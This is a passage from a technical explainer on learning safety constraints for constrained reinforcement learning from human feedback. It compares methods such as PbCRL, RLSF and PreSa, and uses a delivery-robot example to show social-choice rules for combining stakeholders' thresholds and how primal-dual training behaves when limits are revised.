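The width of the dead zone, δ, works somewhat like a hidden threshold. On Goal, the true cost fell from 28.05 to 18.50 to 16.49 as δ rose from 0 to 1 to 2. Li and colleagues chose δ = 1 partly because it brought the learned costs closest to the true ones. Nobody could make that check in a real application where the true costs are unknown.

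PbCRL partly addresses this by adjusting δ while the policy is training. It collects labels on new trajectories, compares the share the labeller rejects with the share the model would reject, and changes δ to bring the two closer. This stage used 2,000 of the 20,000 queries. Without it, the policies exceeded the limit on both tasks where the researchers tried removing it, with costs of 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push.

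Real labels will contain mistakes. On Goal, with 10% of the preference labels corrupted, PbCRL's learned costs were still closer to the true distribution than the standard model's, but with 30% corrupted they were slightly further away. On a driving task with a blocked road, the two models were almost equally close to the true distribution even with clean labels, and the standard model still broke the limit. A better match to the tail therefore probably does not fully explain PbCRL's results.

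### Acceptable runs and acceptable averages

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 on 90% of runs and 30 on the other 10%. Its average cost is 3, so it satisfies a constraint that limits average cost to d = 5. But a labeller who rejects every run with a cost above 5 will reject 10% of its runs. A developer who sees these rejections may wrongly conclude that the policy violates the constraint.

A second policy might have a cost of 0 on nine runs in ten and 100 on the other. It gets the same labels as the first, but its average cost is 10, twice the threshold. No number of yes-or-no safety labels can distinguish these two policies. PbCRL's adjustment of δ can't either, because it matches the share of rejected runs.

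Comparisons can show that a run with a cost of 100 is worse than one with a cost of 30, but not by how much. People's mistakes provide some information about the size of the difference, because people disagree more often when two runs have similar costs, and the Bradley-Terry model fits frequent disagreement with a small difference in cost. A script that never makes mistakes provides only the order. In these experiments, it helps that the learned cost is a sum over steps. If the network learns to assign about the same cost to every collision, its total for 100 collisions will be much higher than its total for 30.

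For the delivery robot, the two ways of reading a label lead to different thresholds. Suppose the official rejects every week with more than 5 incidents. The operator could take this to mean that the average should be at most 5 per week. If incidents occur independently, with at most one per trip, she would reject 38% of weeks at an average of 5. If the operator instead wants her to reject at most 10% of weeks, the average has to fall to about 3.2, which lowers the reward from 8.33 to 6.67 per trip. Her labels are the same in both cases, so the operator needs to ask her how many weeks with more than 5 incidents she would accept.

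Once the stakeholder has labeled the weeks, the operator can turn her labels into a chance constraint by setting the threshold d to the share of rejected weeks she tolerates. The operator then doesn't have to guess how bad the rejected weeks are.

The length of the recording also affects how strict the labels are. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) used a script to label short segments, with the limit scaled to their length. With a limit of 25 collisions per 1,000 steps, for example, a 100-step segment could contain at most 2. A run with ten collisions close together would then include an unsafe segment, even though its total is well below 25. A policy that keeps every segment within its scaled limit also meets the limit for the whole run, so the scaled limit may be too strict but not too lenient. People who judge short clips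 may be stricter for the same reason, especially if the clip shows little besides a collision.

Gong and colleagues' method, PreSa, trains the policy directly, without learning a cost function, to make accepted segments more likely and rejected ones less likely. A parameter δ (unrelated to the dead zone) sets how closely the policy must agree with the labels on average. δ is hard to interpret. At δ = 0.65, the policy for the BallRun task used 43% of the permitted cost, while the policy for a drone task used 183%. The drone policy came within its limit only at δ = 0.95, the highest value tested. A stakeholder could not sensibly choose between 0.65 and 0.95 without seeing the resulting policies.

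The same paper has one of the few tests of such methods with human feedback on control tasks. People labelled trajectories from two simulated driving tasks and later judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They considered 87% of PreSa's trajectories safe at an intersection and 83% on a U-turn, compared with 80% and 73% for a method trained only on people's overall preferences. This is only weak support for asking about safety separately, because each figure comes from ten trajectories in each of three training runs, and the difference at the intersection is about two trajectories.

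### Labels that report whether anything went wrong

In the methods so far, labellers judge whether a run as a whole is acceptable. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced RLSF, in which labellers instead judge whether anything unsafe happened at any point in a segment. This should produce more consistent answers, because labellers don't have to decide how many violations are too many. But a segment with one collision gets the same label as a segment with twenty, so the labels don't show how many collisions people would tolerate. RLSF therefore needs the threshold in advance. It also assumes that the cost of each step is either 0 or 1.

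If p(s, a) is the probability that a step is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product over its steps. For long segments this product is too small to train on. Even if every step is 99% likely to be safe, the product over 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. RLSF avoids the product by giving each step the label of its segment and training a classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate is

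p(s, a) = g/(g + b),

where g and b are how often the step appears in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if this is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

A harmless step can get a cost of 1 because of what tends to happen before or after it. Suppose the delivery robot crosses a quiet courtyard on the way to a busy junction, and something goes wrong at the junction on 60 of 100 such trips. If each trip is one segment, the courtyard gets p = 0.4 and a cost of 1, although nothing ever goes wrong there. A harmful step can't get a cost of 0 if the labels are correct and cover every state, so Chirra and colleagues can prove that a policy within the threshold on the learned cost is also within it on the true cost.

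This guarantee can greatly reduce performance. In Li and colleagues' tests on Button, where the limit was 40 collisions, RLSF caused only 4.26, and its return was negative. The learned cost of the same policy was 78, so the policy appeared to be at nearly twice the limit when its actual collisions were about a tenth of the limit.

RLSF does much better with labels for single steps. Chirra and colleagues used such labels on their harder tasks. On Goal, they reached a return of 24.65 at a cost of 35.08, under a limit of 40, while the best run of a learner that knew the true costs returned 26.16. The labels again came from a script, and few people would want to label a recording step by step. For longer segments, they suggest raising the threshold by a constant to offset the inflated costs. This improved the return on the one task where they tried it, but the guarantee fails if the constant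 is larger than the error, which is unknown.

Keeping the threshold separate helps when stakeholders change their minds. An operator using RLSF can move d from 5 to 3 without collecting new labels, because the labels only mark which events count. With PbCRL, the labellers would have to judge the trajectories again, because the old limit is built into their labels. A separate cost function can also transfer to another robot. Chirra and colleagues learned costs with a simple simulated robot on Goal and reused them to train a robot with a different body. The second robot's cost was 37.31, within the limit of 40, and its return was 1.20, compared with 1.45 when trained on the true costs.

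### Inferring limits from experts

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from experts' behaviour instead of asking for verdicts. As the survey by Liu and colleagues explains, the learner first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible and compares it with the experts' demonstrations. If the policy takes a shortcut that the experts never use, the learner infers that the shortcut is forbidden and trains a new policy that has to avoid it. It repeats this until the policy behaves like the experts.

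The method usually assumes that the reward is known and that the experts obeyed the constraint. The reward must be known because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Suppose human couriers avoid a cobbled street because it is uncomfortable to cycle on. If the robot's reward doesn't include comfort, the learner will infer that the street is off limits.

Demonstrations also give little information about the exact threshold. Suppose an expert always drives as in policy B, with 4 incidents per 100 trips. If she was willing to mix policies to earn more, her limit must be 4. If she wasn't, it could be anything from 4 to just under 10, since B is the best single policy throughout that range. Her behaviour may also depend on conditions. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a motorway, where drivers can leave smaller gaps in slow, dense traffic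 and good weather than at high speed in bad weather. A single distance limit learned from both situations might be too strict for one and too loose for the other.

Demonstrations are hard to collect when people can't operate the machine, or when, as Chirra and colleagues point out, a robot arm doesn't move like a human one. Liu and colleagues mention learning from interventions as an alternative. A supervisor can press a stop button without knowing how to drive the robot, and the timing helps show what she objected to.

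It also matters whose behaviour the learner observes. If couriers cause 4 incidents per 100 trips, that may show what couriers and their employers will tolerate, but the pedestrians they hit have not agreed to it. Labels give pedestrians a way to contribute, because they can mark a recording as unacceptable even though they can't demonstrate how they would like the robot to drive.

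## Combining the thresholds of stakeholders who disagree

Suppose three stakeholders each name a limit on a robot's incidents per 100 trips. Residents want at most 2, the regulator 4, and the operator 9. The robot can run under only one limit at a time, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining the three.

| Rule | Limit | Reward per trip | Limit if residents claim 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 2 | 4.67 | 0 (impossible to meet) |
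| Median | 4 | 8.00 | 4 |
| Mean | 5 | 8.33 | 4.33 |
| One of the three, drawn at random | 2, 4 or 9 | 7.44 on average | 0 (impossible to meet), 4 or 9 |

The random draw allows 5 incidents on average, as the mean does, but its average reward is 0.89 lower per trip. The trade-off curve is concave, so the reward lost in periods with a limit of 2 is larger than the reward gained in periods with a limit of 9.

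A developer who writes each stakeholder's limit into the CMDP as a separate constraint is in effect choosing the strictest rule, because a policy meets J_C ≤ 2, J_C ≤ 4 and J_C ≤ 9 exactly when it meets J_C ≤ 2. During primal-dual training, the multipliers for 4 and 9 fall to zero, so those limits stop affecting the policy.

Using the strictest threshold that any stakeholder sets gives each of them a veto over looser limits. This makes sense if nobody may impose the harm on an unwilling person, but adding stakeholders can never loosen the limit. If each person has an independent 5% chance of demanding the lowest feasible level, a panel of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one who does.

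### Exaggeration and the median

If the limit is the mean of the stakeholders' answers, residents can pull it towards 2 by claiming 0, and the operator can respond by claiming 20. Restricting answers to the useful range of 1 to 10 limits the damage, but all three stakeholders would still misreport what they want. Residents would answer 1, the operator would answer 10, and the regulator, who wants 4, would also have to answer 1 to bring the mean to a reasonable 4.

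Under the median, residents gain nothing by claiming 0, because the middle answer is still 4. Residents could move the limit only by claiming more than 4, and the operator only by claiming less than 4, and either change would make the limit worse for whoever caused it. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

This argument requires each stakeholder's preferences to be single-peaked, meaning that she has a favourite limit and, on each side of it, likes limits less the further away they are. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with introducing the idea in 1948 and showing that the median favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. In the robot's case, the regulator and the operator prefer 4 to any lower limit, and the regulator and the residents prefer it to any higher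 one.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the rules of this kind. Suppose n stakeholders with single-peaked preferences each report a favourite. A rule is strategy-proof, treats stakeholders alike and never picks a limit that everyone likes less than some other exactly when it has the form

limit = median(t₁, …, tₙ, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the t's are the reported favourites and the x's are fixed ballots that the designer casts in advance. With three stakeholders there are two fixed ballots. Placing one at each end of the range gives the ordinary median, as *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) notes for the general case. Placing both at 1 gives the strictest rule, since the median of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 9 is 2. The strictest rule is therefore also strategy-proof, and its weakness is that one sincere but extreme stakeholder decides everything. If the city places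 both fixed ballots at 3, the limit is 3, and it stays there unless all three stakeholders want a higher limit or all three want a lower one.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes a wider family of rules with n + 1 fixed ballots. These rules can choose a limit that everyone likes less than another. The city can use one of these rules to impose a ceiling. With fixed ballots at 1, 1, 6 and 6, the stakeholders' limits of 2, 4 and 9 still give 4, but three stakeholders who all wanted 9 would get 6.

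An even number of stakeholders gives two middle answers. If an insurer joins and asks for 3, the middle answers are 3 and 4. Choosing the lower one is still strategy-proof, but averaging them to get 3.5 isn't, because the insurer could claim 2, which makes the middle answers 2 and 4, and get the 3 it wants.

### When preferences have a single peak

Suppose a stakeholder scores a limit of d incidents by V(d) − h(d), where h(d) is the harm she assigns to d incidents. V(d) is concave, so if each further incident is at least as bad as the last, her score is also concave and her preferences are single-peaked.

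If a stakeholder considers every incident equally bad, her preferred threshold will usually be at a corner of the curve, at 1, 4 or 10. The residents' choice of 2 suggests that each further incident seems worse to them than the last. With h(d) = 5d²/12, for example, their score is 2.58 at d = 1, 3 at d = 2 and 1.33 at d = 4. Or they may have named 2 without thinking about deliveries.

Single-peakedness can fail if the operator refuses to randomise between policies. Suppose the robot has another policy with a reward of 8.2 and 7 incidents, which is worse than a mix of A and B with the same number of incidents. A stakeholder who subtracts 0.3 points for each incident scores A at 7, B at 6.8 and the new policy at 6.1. She likes A best, with 10 incidents, but prefers B, with 4, to the new policy, with 7.

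Including a ban on the robot among the options can cause the same problem. The official from the earlier example, who subtracted 1 point per incident and 3 for clutter, scores a limit of 4 at 1, a ban at 0 and a limit of 2 at −0.33. Suppose she votes with a resident who ranks a ban first, then a limit of 2, then a limit of 4, and a shopkeeper who ranks a limit of 2 first, then a limit of 4, then a ban. Two of the three voters prefer a ban to a limit of 2, two prefer a limit of 2 to a limit of 4, and two prefer a limit of 4 to a ban. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three results.

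### Giving some stakeholders more say

The residents bear the risk and the regulator answers for public safety, so the city may not want to treat all three alike. Generalised median voter schemes allow for this while remaining strategy-proof. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) defines them by

limit = min over groups S of max{highest favourite in S, β_S}.

Here β_S is the lowest limit that the members of group S can impose if they all want it, and adding a member to a group never raises it. Suppose the regulator can impose any feasible limit by itself, the residents can go no lower than 3 without the regulator, and the operator cannot tighten the limit alone. If the residents favour a limit of 2, the regulator 4 and the operator 9, the residents can impose 3 and the regulator would impose 4. No other group would impose a limit below 3, so the limit is 3 and the reward is 6.33.

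Residents still have no reason to claim 0, since they would get 3 either way. The city has to justify the 3 in public, but people can debate that number more easily than a weight hidden in a formula.

### Limits on several quantities

Constraints on different costs can all bind at once. Suppose residents also care about how long the robot blocks the pavement. It does so for 1 minute per trip under A, 6 under B (where it often waits for people to pass) and 2 under C. With limits of 5 incidents per 100 trips and 4 minutes per trip, the best mix uses A on 26% of trips, B on 56% and C on 18%. This mix meets both limits exactly and earns 7.62, compared with 8.33 under the incident limit alone.

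Stakeholders could vote on each limit separately and take the medians, but those medians may be impossible to meet together. In the earlier example, 5% of deliveries are late under A, 10% under B and 40% under C. Suppose three people name these limits.

| | Incidents per 100 trips | Late deliveries | Minutes of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 4 | 10% | 6 |
| Second person | 4 | 40% | 2 |
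| Third person | 10 | 10% | 2 |
| *Median* | *4* | *10%* | *2* |

Each person's limits are achievable, since B meets the first set, C the second and A the third. But only using B on every trip meets the median limits for both incidents and lateness, and B blocks the pavement for 6 minutes.

With only two limits, some policy can meet both medians if everyone names a feasible pair. A majority wants a first limit at or below its median, and a majority wants a second limit at or below its median. Any two majorities share at least one person, and a policy that meets that person's limits also meets both medians. With three limits, there may be no one whose limits are all at or below the medians, so the medians may be infeasible together. Even with two, they may be infeasible if people answer without seeing the trade-offs, because each person may name a pair that no policy can meet.

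Moulin notes that single-peakedness doesn't extend directly to two dimensions. A resident's favourite incident limit may depend on how much blocking the robot causes, so she can't sensibly choose either limit before knowing the other. The operator could instead offer complete packages of limits that it has checked for feasibility, but these have no natural order from strict to lenient, so there is no median to select.

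### Finding a mix that everyone accepts

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, look for a lottery that meets every stakeholder's personal standard, without asking anyone to state that standard. A lottery assigns a probability to each of m options, and stakeholders only accept or reject each proposed lottery. Choo and colleagues assume that each stakeholder gives every option a score from 0 to 1 and accepts a lottery if its average score is at least her minimum. Subtracting the scores and minimums from 1 turns them into costs and thresholds. The example below shows their three-stakeholder case in these terms.

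| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |

Each option on its own is unacceptable to at least one stakeholder. But a lottery over the options with probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15 has average costs of 0.36, 0.275 and 0.68, which are low enough for all three stakeholders to accept.

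To learn one stakeholder's constraint, the method starts with a question about each option on its own. It then takes pairs of options, one she accepts and one she rejects, and uses bisection to find the mix at which her answer changes. Stakeholder 2 accepts a mix of options 1 and 2 once option 2 has a probability of at least 0.625, and a mix of options 3 and 2 once option 2 has a probability of at least 0.4. These two turning points determine her constraint, 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₃ ≤ 0.3. If all scores and minimums are multiples of 0.1, each turning point takes eight questions, so one stakeholder answers 19 questions in total, including the three about single options.

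The method saves questions by learning a constraint only when a stakeholder rejects a proposal. Applied to the example, it runs as follows.

1. It proposes option 1. Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 2 rejects, so it learns stakeholder 2's constraint.
2. It proposes the lottery with the most weight on option 1 that stakeholder 2 would accept, which is (0.375, 0.625, 0). Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 3 rejects, so it learns stakeholder 3's constraint.
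3. It proposes (0.297, 0.578, 0.125), which meets both known constraints. Stakeholder 1 accepts, and the search ends.

This takes 43 questions, whereas learning all three constraints would take 57. The method never finds out what stakeholder 1's threshold is.

Choo and colleagues also prove how the number of questions grows with the number of stakeholders n, the number of options m and the precision ε (0.1 in the example). The table leaves out constant factors.

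| Method | Questions |
|---|---|
| Learn every constraint | nm log(1/ε) |
| Learn a constraint only after a rejection | n² + nm log(1/ε) in the worst case |
| Sample stakeholders at random | nm log n + min{n, m³ log n} · m log(1/ε) on average |
| Lower bound for any method that is always right | (n − min{n, m}) + (min{n, m} − 1) log(1/ε) |

Every method must ask each stakeholder at least once before announcing an acceptable lottery, because anyone it hasn't asked might reject everything. In the worst case, learning constraints only after rejections is no better than learning every constraint, since all n stakeholders may reject something. It works well when a few demanding stakeholders determine the answer, and better still when they are asked first.

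The random method learns the constraints of a small sample of stakeholders, finds a lottery that satisfies them, and asks all stakeholders whether they accept it. Those who reject it become more likely to be in the next sample. With three options the sample size is 64, so the method doesn't help a committee of ten, but it could help in a consultation with thousands of people.

All these results assume that stakeholders never make mistakes, and Choo and colleagues leave noisy answers to future work. If each answer is wrong one time in ten, a stakeholder gets all 19 right only 14% of the time. People may also find it hard to say whether they accept a 37.5% chance of one option and a 62.5% chance of another.

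### Proof that no mix will do

When no lottery satisfies everyone, some group of at most m stakeholders already has incompatible constraints, however many others there are. Choo and colleagues prove this using a theorem from geometry, and the method can identify such a group without further questions.

Suppose the operator needs a reward of at least 6 per trip to stay in business, and the residents insist on at most 2 incidents. The best reward at that limit is 4.67, so no policy can satisfy both. The regulator's limit of 4 incidents doesn't cause this conflict, and changing it wouldn't help. To resolve the conflict, the residents must accept 2.8 incidents, the operator must accept a reward of 4.67, or somebody must improve the robot.

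Suppose engineers then find a new policy with a reward of 7 and 1.5 incidents. It satisfies all three stakeholders, and the best reward at a limit of 2 rises from 4.67 to 7.2. This is why a proof of infeasibility is useful. With one, the operator knows to stop searching for a compromise among the existing policies and work on better ones.

A natural alternative is to satisfy as many stakeholders as possible. Choo and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even when the operator knows every score and threshold, although a case with only three policies can be solved by hand. This approach also means overruling someone, and counting acceptances gives a resident's fear of injury the same weight as a customer's dislike of waiting.

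Like the strictest rule, unanimity has the weakness that any stakeholder can block a deal. It also rewards bluffing. If the operator needs 6 but insists on 7.1, it can reject the new policy by itself and obtain a mix with B, which has more incidents. Choo and colleagues deliberately do not consider strategic answers, so their guarantees hold only if stakeholders answer honestly.

### Acceptable on average, rejected in practice

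A lottery that everyone accepts may still produce an option that someone rejects. In the three-stakeholder example, it always does. Under the lottery (0.25, 0.60, 0.15), stakeholder 3 has an 85% chance of getting an option she would reject, stakeholder 2 has a 40% chance and stakeholder 1 has a 15% chance.

This objection is weaker when the operator draws often. Choo and colleagues have in mind systems that send, say, 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a safer one. Over thousands of requests, each stakeholder gets something very close to the average that she accepted. If a city instead draws one option and keeps it for five years, stakeholder 3 will probably spend those years with something she considers unacceptable, even if the draw was fair.

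Frequent draws don't help a person who meets the robot only once. If she objects to fast driving itself, rather than to the average number of incidents, the operator should rule out policy A for everyone, because a threshold on expected cost can't capture her objection.

### Voting on whole policies

Stakeholders may care about too many aspects of a robot's behaviour for a short list of limits to capture their views. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) give each person a separate reward function and ask which policy the group should choose.

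If we add up the stakeholders' reward functions, the result depends on the scale of each stakeholder's scores. Suppose the operator's score is the reward per trip and the residents' score is minus the number of incidents. The totals are 0 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so B wins. Doubling the residents' scores changes the totals to −10, 0 and 1, so C wins. The residents rank the policies the same way in both cases, so their behaviour can't show which scale is right.

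Alamdari and colleagues therefore use only rankings. There are infinitely many policies, so they measure a policy's rank for each person by the share of policies that person likes less. They calculate this share as a fraction of the volume of the set of valid occupancy measures. For the robot, this set is the triangle of all mixes of A, B and C. Residents prefer policy B to 67% of the policies in the triangle, and the operator prefers it to 71%.

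Familiar voting rules then apply. The Borda count adds up each policy's ranks, and B wins with 1.38, while A and C score 1 each. In larger problems, finding the winner under Borda and some other voting rules is computationally hard, and Alamdari and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method.

Their proportional veto core lets one-third of the stakeholders veto the third of all policies that they like least. More generally, a group can block a policy if its members all prefer a large enough set of other policies. Suppose the three stakeholders are the residents, who want only fewer incidents, the operator, who wants only more reward, and the regulator. Along the trade-off curve, the residents can block any limit above 5.76 and the operator any limit below 3.05. These two vetoes rule out the residents' limit of 2 and the operator's 9, but not the regulator's 4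 or the mean of 5.

In their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues favoured another rule, quantile fairness, which gives each stakeholder a policy that ranks reasonably high in their own ordering. If the operator and the residents count equally, the best such guarantee comes from setting the robot's limit at 3.93, which both sides prefer to 68% of the triangle.

Measuring ranks by volume avoids the scaling problem but makes the result depend on policies that nobody wants. Suppose the robot could also drive recklessly, with a reward of 10 and 30 incidents. Policy A earns the same reward with fewer incidents, so no stakeholder would choose the reckless policy over A. But including the reckless policy gives A a Borda total of 1.53, ahead of B with 1.48, because the residents now rank A above a larger share of the policies. Any real robot has many senseless policies, so they could change the result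 a great deal.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to systems trained on human feedback. The theorem concerns voting rules that always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and compare any two options without regard to the others. With three or more options and no restriction on preferences, any such rule must let one person dictate the result. A single threshold with single-peaked preferences avoids this result, which is a good reason to reduce a dispute to one threshold when the stakeholders' concerns allow it.

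### Bargaining and negotiated constraints

Unlike voting rules, bargaining methods take into account what happens if the parties fail to agree, and this fallback largely determines the result. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback.

Suppose that without an agreement the residents and the operator will go to court, which is equally likely to restrict the robot to C or to permit A. On average the court gives a reward of 6.5 and 5.5 incidents, so the two sides should choose d to maximise

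(V(d) − 6.5)(5.5 − d).

The bargained limit is 4, which gives the operator 1.5 more points and the residents 1.5 fewer incidents than the fallback. If better lawyers give the operator a three-in-four chance of winning, the fallback becomes 8.25 points and 7.75 incidents, and the bargained limit rises to 6.25. The streets and the residents' fears haven't changed, so the limit reflects both the operator's power and people's views of acceptable harm.

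Rescaling one side's scores doesn't change which option has the highest product, because doubling that side's gains doubles every product. But the choice does depend on where the zero point is set. Alamdari and colleagues criticise methods that maximise Nash welfare, the product of everyone's total rewards, because adding a constant to one person's rewards can change the winner.

The framework of Vineis and colleagues accepts many such compromise rules, including some from bargaining theory. It scores each rule on several measures, which the user weights, and selects the rule with the best weighted score. This makes the comparison transparent, but whoever sets the weights in effect chooses the rule. Vineis and colleagues also assume that stakeholders report their preferences honestly.

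*Ontology-Mediated Neurosymbolic Constraint Acquisition from Multiple Stakeholders* (Bischof, Kainz and Valerio, 2026) proposes a continuing negotiation instead of a single calculation. Its example is a business park at Siemens with solar panels, batteries and electric car chargers. Chatbots interview the drivers and the charging operator, then translate their wishes into a shared formal vocabulary. These wishes become soft constraints with a numerical priority, while physical limits, such as the capacity of a fuse, are hard constraints that nobody may relax.

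Software checks each request against the hard constraints. If a driver asks for 90 kWh in a battery that holds 60, the software identifies the constraints that make this impossible, and the chatbot explains them and prompts the driver for a new request. A request for a full charge by 16:00 passes the check, but there may not be enough power to meet it if many cars arrive on the same morning. A scheduler then relaxes the lowest-priority requests, and the driver might get an 80% charge.

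For the delivery robot, the check would flag a resident who asks for a limit of 0.5 incidents, since even policy C causes 1. It would not detect the conflict between the residents' limit of 2 and the operator's need for a reward of 6, because it doesn't compare soft constraints with each other. A proof of infeasibility in the style of Choo and colleagues would be useful here.

The priorities would then settle the conflict. Suppose the penalty for relaxing a wish is its priority times the shortfall. Let p be the priority of the residents' limit, per incident, and q that of the operator's reward, per point. Raising the limit from 2 to 2.8 adds 0.8p to the total penalty and removes 1.33q. The residents therefore get everything they asked for if p is above 1.67q, and the operator does if p is below it. The ratio p/q is the number of points of reward that count as much as one incident, and a small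 change in either priority can reverse the result.

Bischof and colleagues present only a design. They haven't built the chatbots or the extension for soft constraints, and they report no evaluation. They acknowledge that self-interested groups may misreport their priorities, and they warn that the check can't detect a chatbot's mistranslation if the result is feasible. For example, a resident who said "two a week" could end up with a limit of two a day, so each stakeholder should confirm the final constraint in plain words.

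### Who is counted and who bears the harm

The median protects against false answers, but a biased choice of stakeholders can still shift it even when everyone answers truthfully. If the operator persuades the city to count its two largest customers, who also want 9, the median of 2, 4, 9, 9 and 9 is 9. If the city instead counts three residents' associations separately, the median of 2, 2, 2, 4 and 9 is 2.

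Vineis and colleagues define an actor as any real or symbolic entity that the system's decisions influence. The definition is broad enough to include someone speaking for future residents, but it doesn't specify how many votes each actor should have. They also mention the danger of "participation washing", in which a consultation lends legitimacy to a decision without affecting it. A city can reduce both problems by publishing the list of stakeholders and the rule for combining their thresholds before anyone proposes a threshold.

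The model itself can also leave people out. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, observe that most formal definitions of fairness represent only the people a system makes decisions about, and rarely include others affected by those decisions, such as the dependants of a prisoner applying for parole. For the delivery robot, a definition based on customers would leave out pedestrians.

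Nashed and colleagues describe a power plant that must sometimes cut off whole neighbourhoods. If its model divides the city into fewer, larger neighbourhoods, some people lose power unnecessarily because the plant can't cut off a smaller area. Merging districts in a cost function can cause similar harm. With a limit of 5 incidents per 100 trips, the delivery robot uses A on one-sixth of its trips. If one district receives a sixth of all trips, the operator could use A on every trip there and B everywhere else. That district would have 10 incidents per 100 trips and the others 4, yet the average would still be 5 and the reward still 8.33. Spreading the A trips evenly across districts would also satisfy the constraint. A separate limit of 5 in each district would prevent the concentration without lowering the reward.

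Districts could also choose different limits. Mishra recommends building systems for particular groups of users instead of seeking one that suits everybody. Suppose two districts with equal numbers of trips choose limits of 2 and 9. The average reward is then 7.17, compared with 8.5 under a common limit of 5.5, which allows the same total number of incidents. Separate limits also work only if people mostly stay in their own district, since a resident who votes for 2 may walk to work in a district where the limit is 9.

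### Labels from people who disagree

Developers who learn a constraint from safety labels often pool the labels of many people. Suppose the residents, the regulator and the operator label the same recordings of weeks with 100 trips, and each rejects any week with more incidents than their own limit. Pooling their labels combines these limits through an aggregation rule that nobody chose.

| Incidents in the week | Share of labels that accept it |
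|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 100% |
| 3 or 4 | 67% |
| 5 to 9 | 33% |
| 10 or more | 0% |

The share of positive labels the developer requires and the number of labels each group has time to supply can determine whose limit becomes the threshold. A model that places its threshold where half the labels are positive puts it between 4 and 5, next to the median labeller's limit. If the developer instead requires 90% of labels to be positive, the threshold falls to the residents' limit of 2. If the operator's staff supply 60% of the labels because they have more time, the 50% point rises to 9.

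Pooling also makes disagreement look like uncertainty. An acceptance rate of 67% could mean that two stakeholders always accept such weeks and one never does, or that all three are unsure and accept them two times in three. More labels or clearer instructions might reduce the uncertainty, but they wouldn't resolve a disagreement between stakeholders.

Pooled comparisons can also lack a clear winner. In an example from Mishra, 30% of labellers rank three trajectories in the order 1, 2, 3, while 45% rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Trajectory 2 has the most first places, but if the developer drops trajectory 3, which has the fewest, and counts those labellers' next choice, trajectory 1 wins with 55%. (Mishra attributes each result to the other rule.) In pairwise comparisons, 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3 and 70% prefer 3 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model gives each trajectory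 a single cost, so it can't reproduce this cycle, and its fitted costs may not represent any of the three groups.

A developer's choice of labellers can remove disagreement before anyone measures it. According to Mishra, OpenAI selected labellers for GPT-4 who agreed with its researchers' judgements, and about half of its labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Mishra also says that developers such as OpenAI did not report how they combined conflicting judgements, and recommends that they publish the rule. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often labellers disagreed or how much the rule mattered.

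A developer who records who gave each label can fit a separate threshold for each labeller or group. For the robot, the developer would fit the cut-off t in Ĉ = a(N − t) three times and should get values just above 2, 4 and 9. The stakeholders can then combine these thresholds using whichever rule they have agreed on, and anyone can check how another rule would change the result.

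## Training when a threshold is tight, impossible or revised

Primal-dual training can run with any threshold the stakeholders choose, even one that no policy can meet. The threshold affects the policy updates only through the multiplier.

### What an impossible limit leaves behind

Suppose the city sets a limit of d = 0.5 incidents per 100 trips for the delivery robot, half of what policy C causes, and the step size is η = 0.1. The multiplier λ starts at 0, where policy A is best. A exceeds the limit by 9.5, so λ rises to 0.95. Policy B is then best for three steps, which raise λ to 2, and after that C is best. C exceeds the limit by 0.5 and no policy has a lower cost, so λ keeps rising by 0.05 a step indefinitely. After another 960 steps, λ is 50.

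This does no harm at first, because C is the safest policy available and was already the best choice at λ = 2. It becomes a problem when the city accepts that 0.5 was a mistake and raises the limit to 5.

| Steps after the revision | Best policy | Change in λ per step | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 121 | C | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 122 to 134 | B | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 135 | A | +0.5 | 0.8 |
| 136 to 140 | B | −0.1 | 0.3 |

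The last two rows then repeat indefinitely. For 121 steps the robot earns 3 points per trip, although the new limit permits 8.33. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, and the policy can't change until later steps have brought that total back down, a problem control engineers call wind-up. A smaller step size doesn't shorten the delay, because it slows the recovery as much as the build-up. Every eight steps at the impossible limit add about one step of recovery.

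The robot adapts more quickly when a limit is tightened. If the city lowers d from 5 to 2 when λ is 0.8, five steps on B raise λ to 1.8. The robot then spends two steps on C for each step on B, which averages exactly 2 incidents. Even after a long period under a loose limit, λ doesn't have to climb back from a negative value, because it can't fall below zero.

With neural networks, a large multiplier also makes training unstable. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained robots to use little energy while reaching a required level of task success. An untrained robot fails at its task, so the constraint starts out violated and λ can grow very large before the robot has learned anything. The combined objective then swings widely, and their training methods are sensitive to such swings.

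An operator who knows the trade-off curve can avoid the delay after a revision by resetting λ to the shadow price at the new limit, which is 1/3 at d = 5. Resetting λ to 0 would put the robot on A at once. Bohez and colleagues instead train one policy for a range of limits and make the multiplier depend on the limit too, so the total built up under the old limit doesn't carry over to the revised one.

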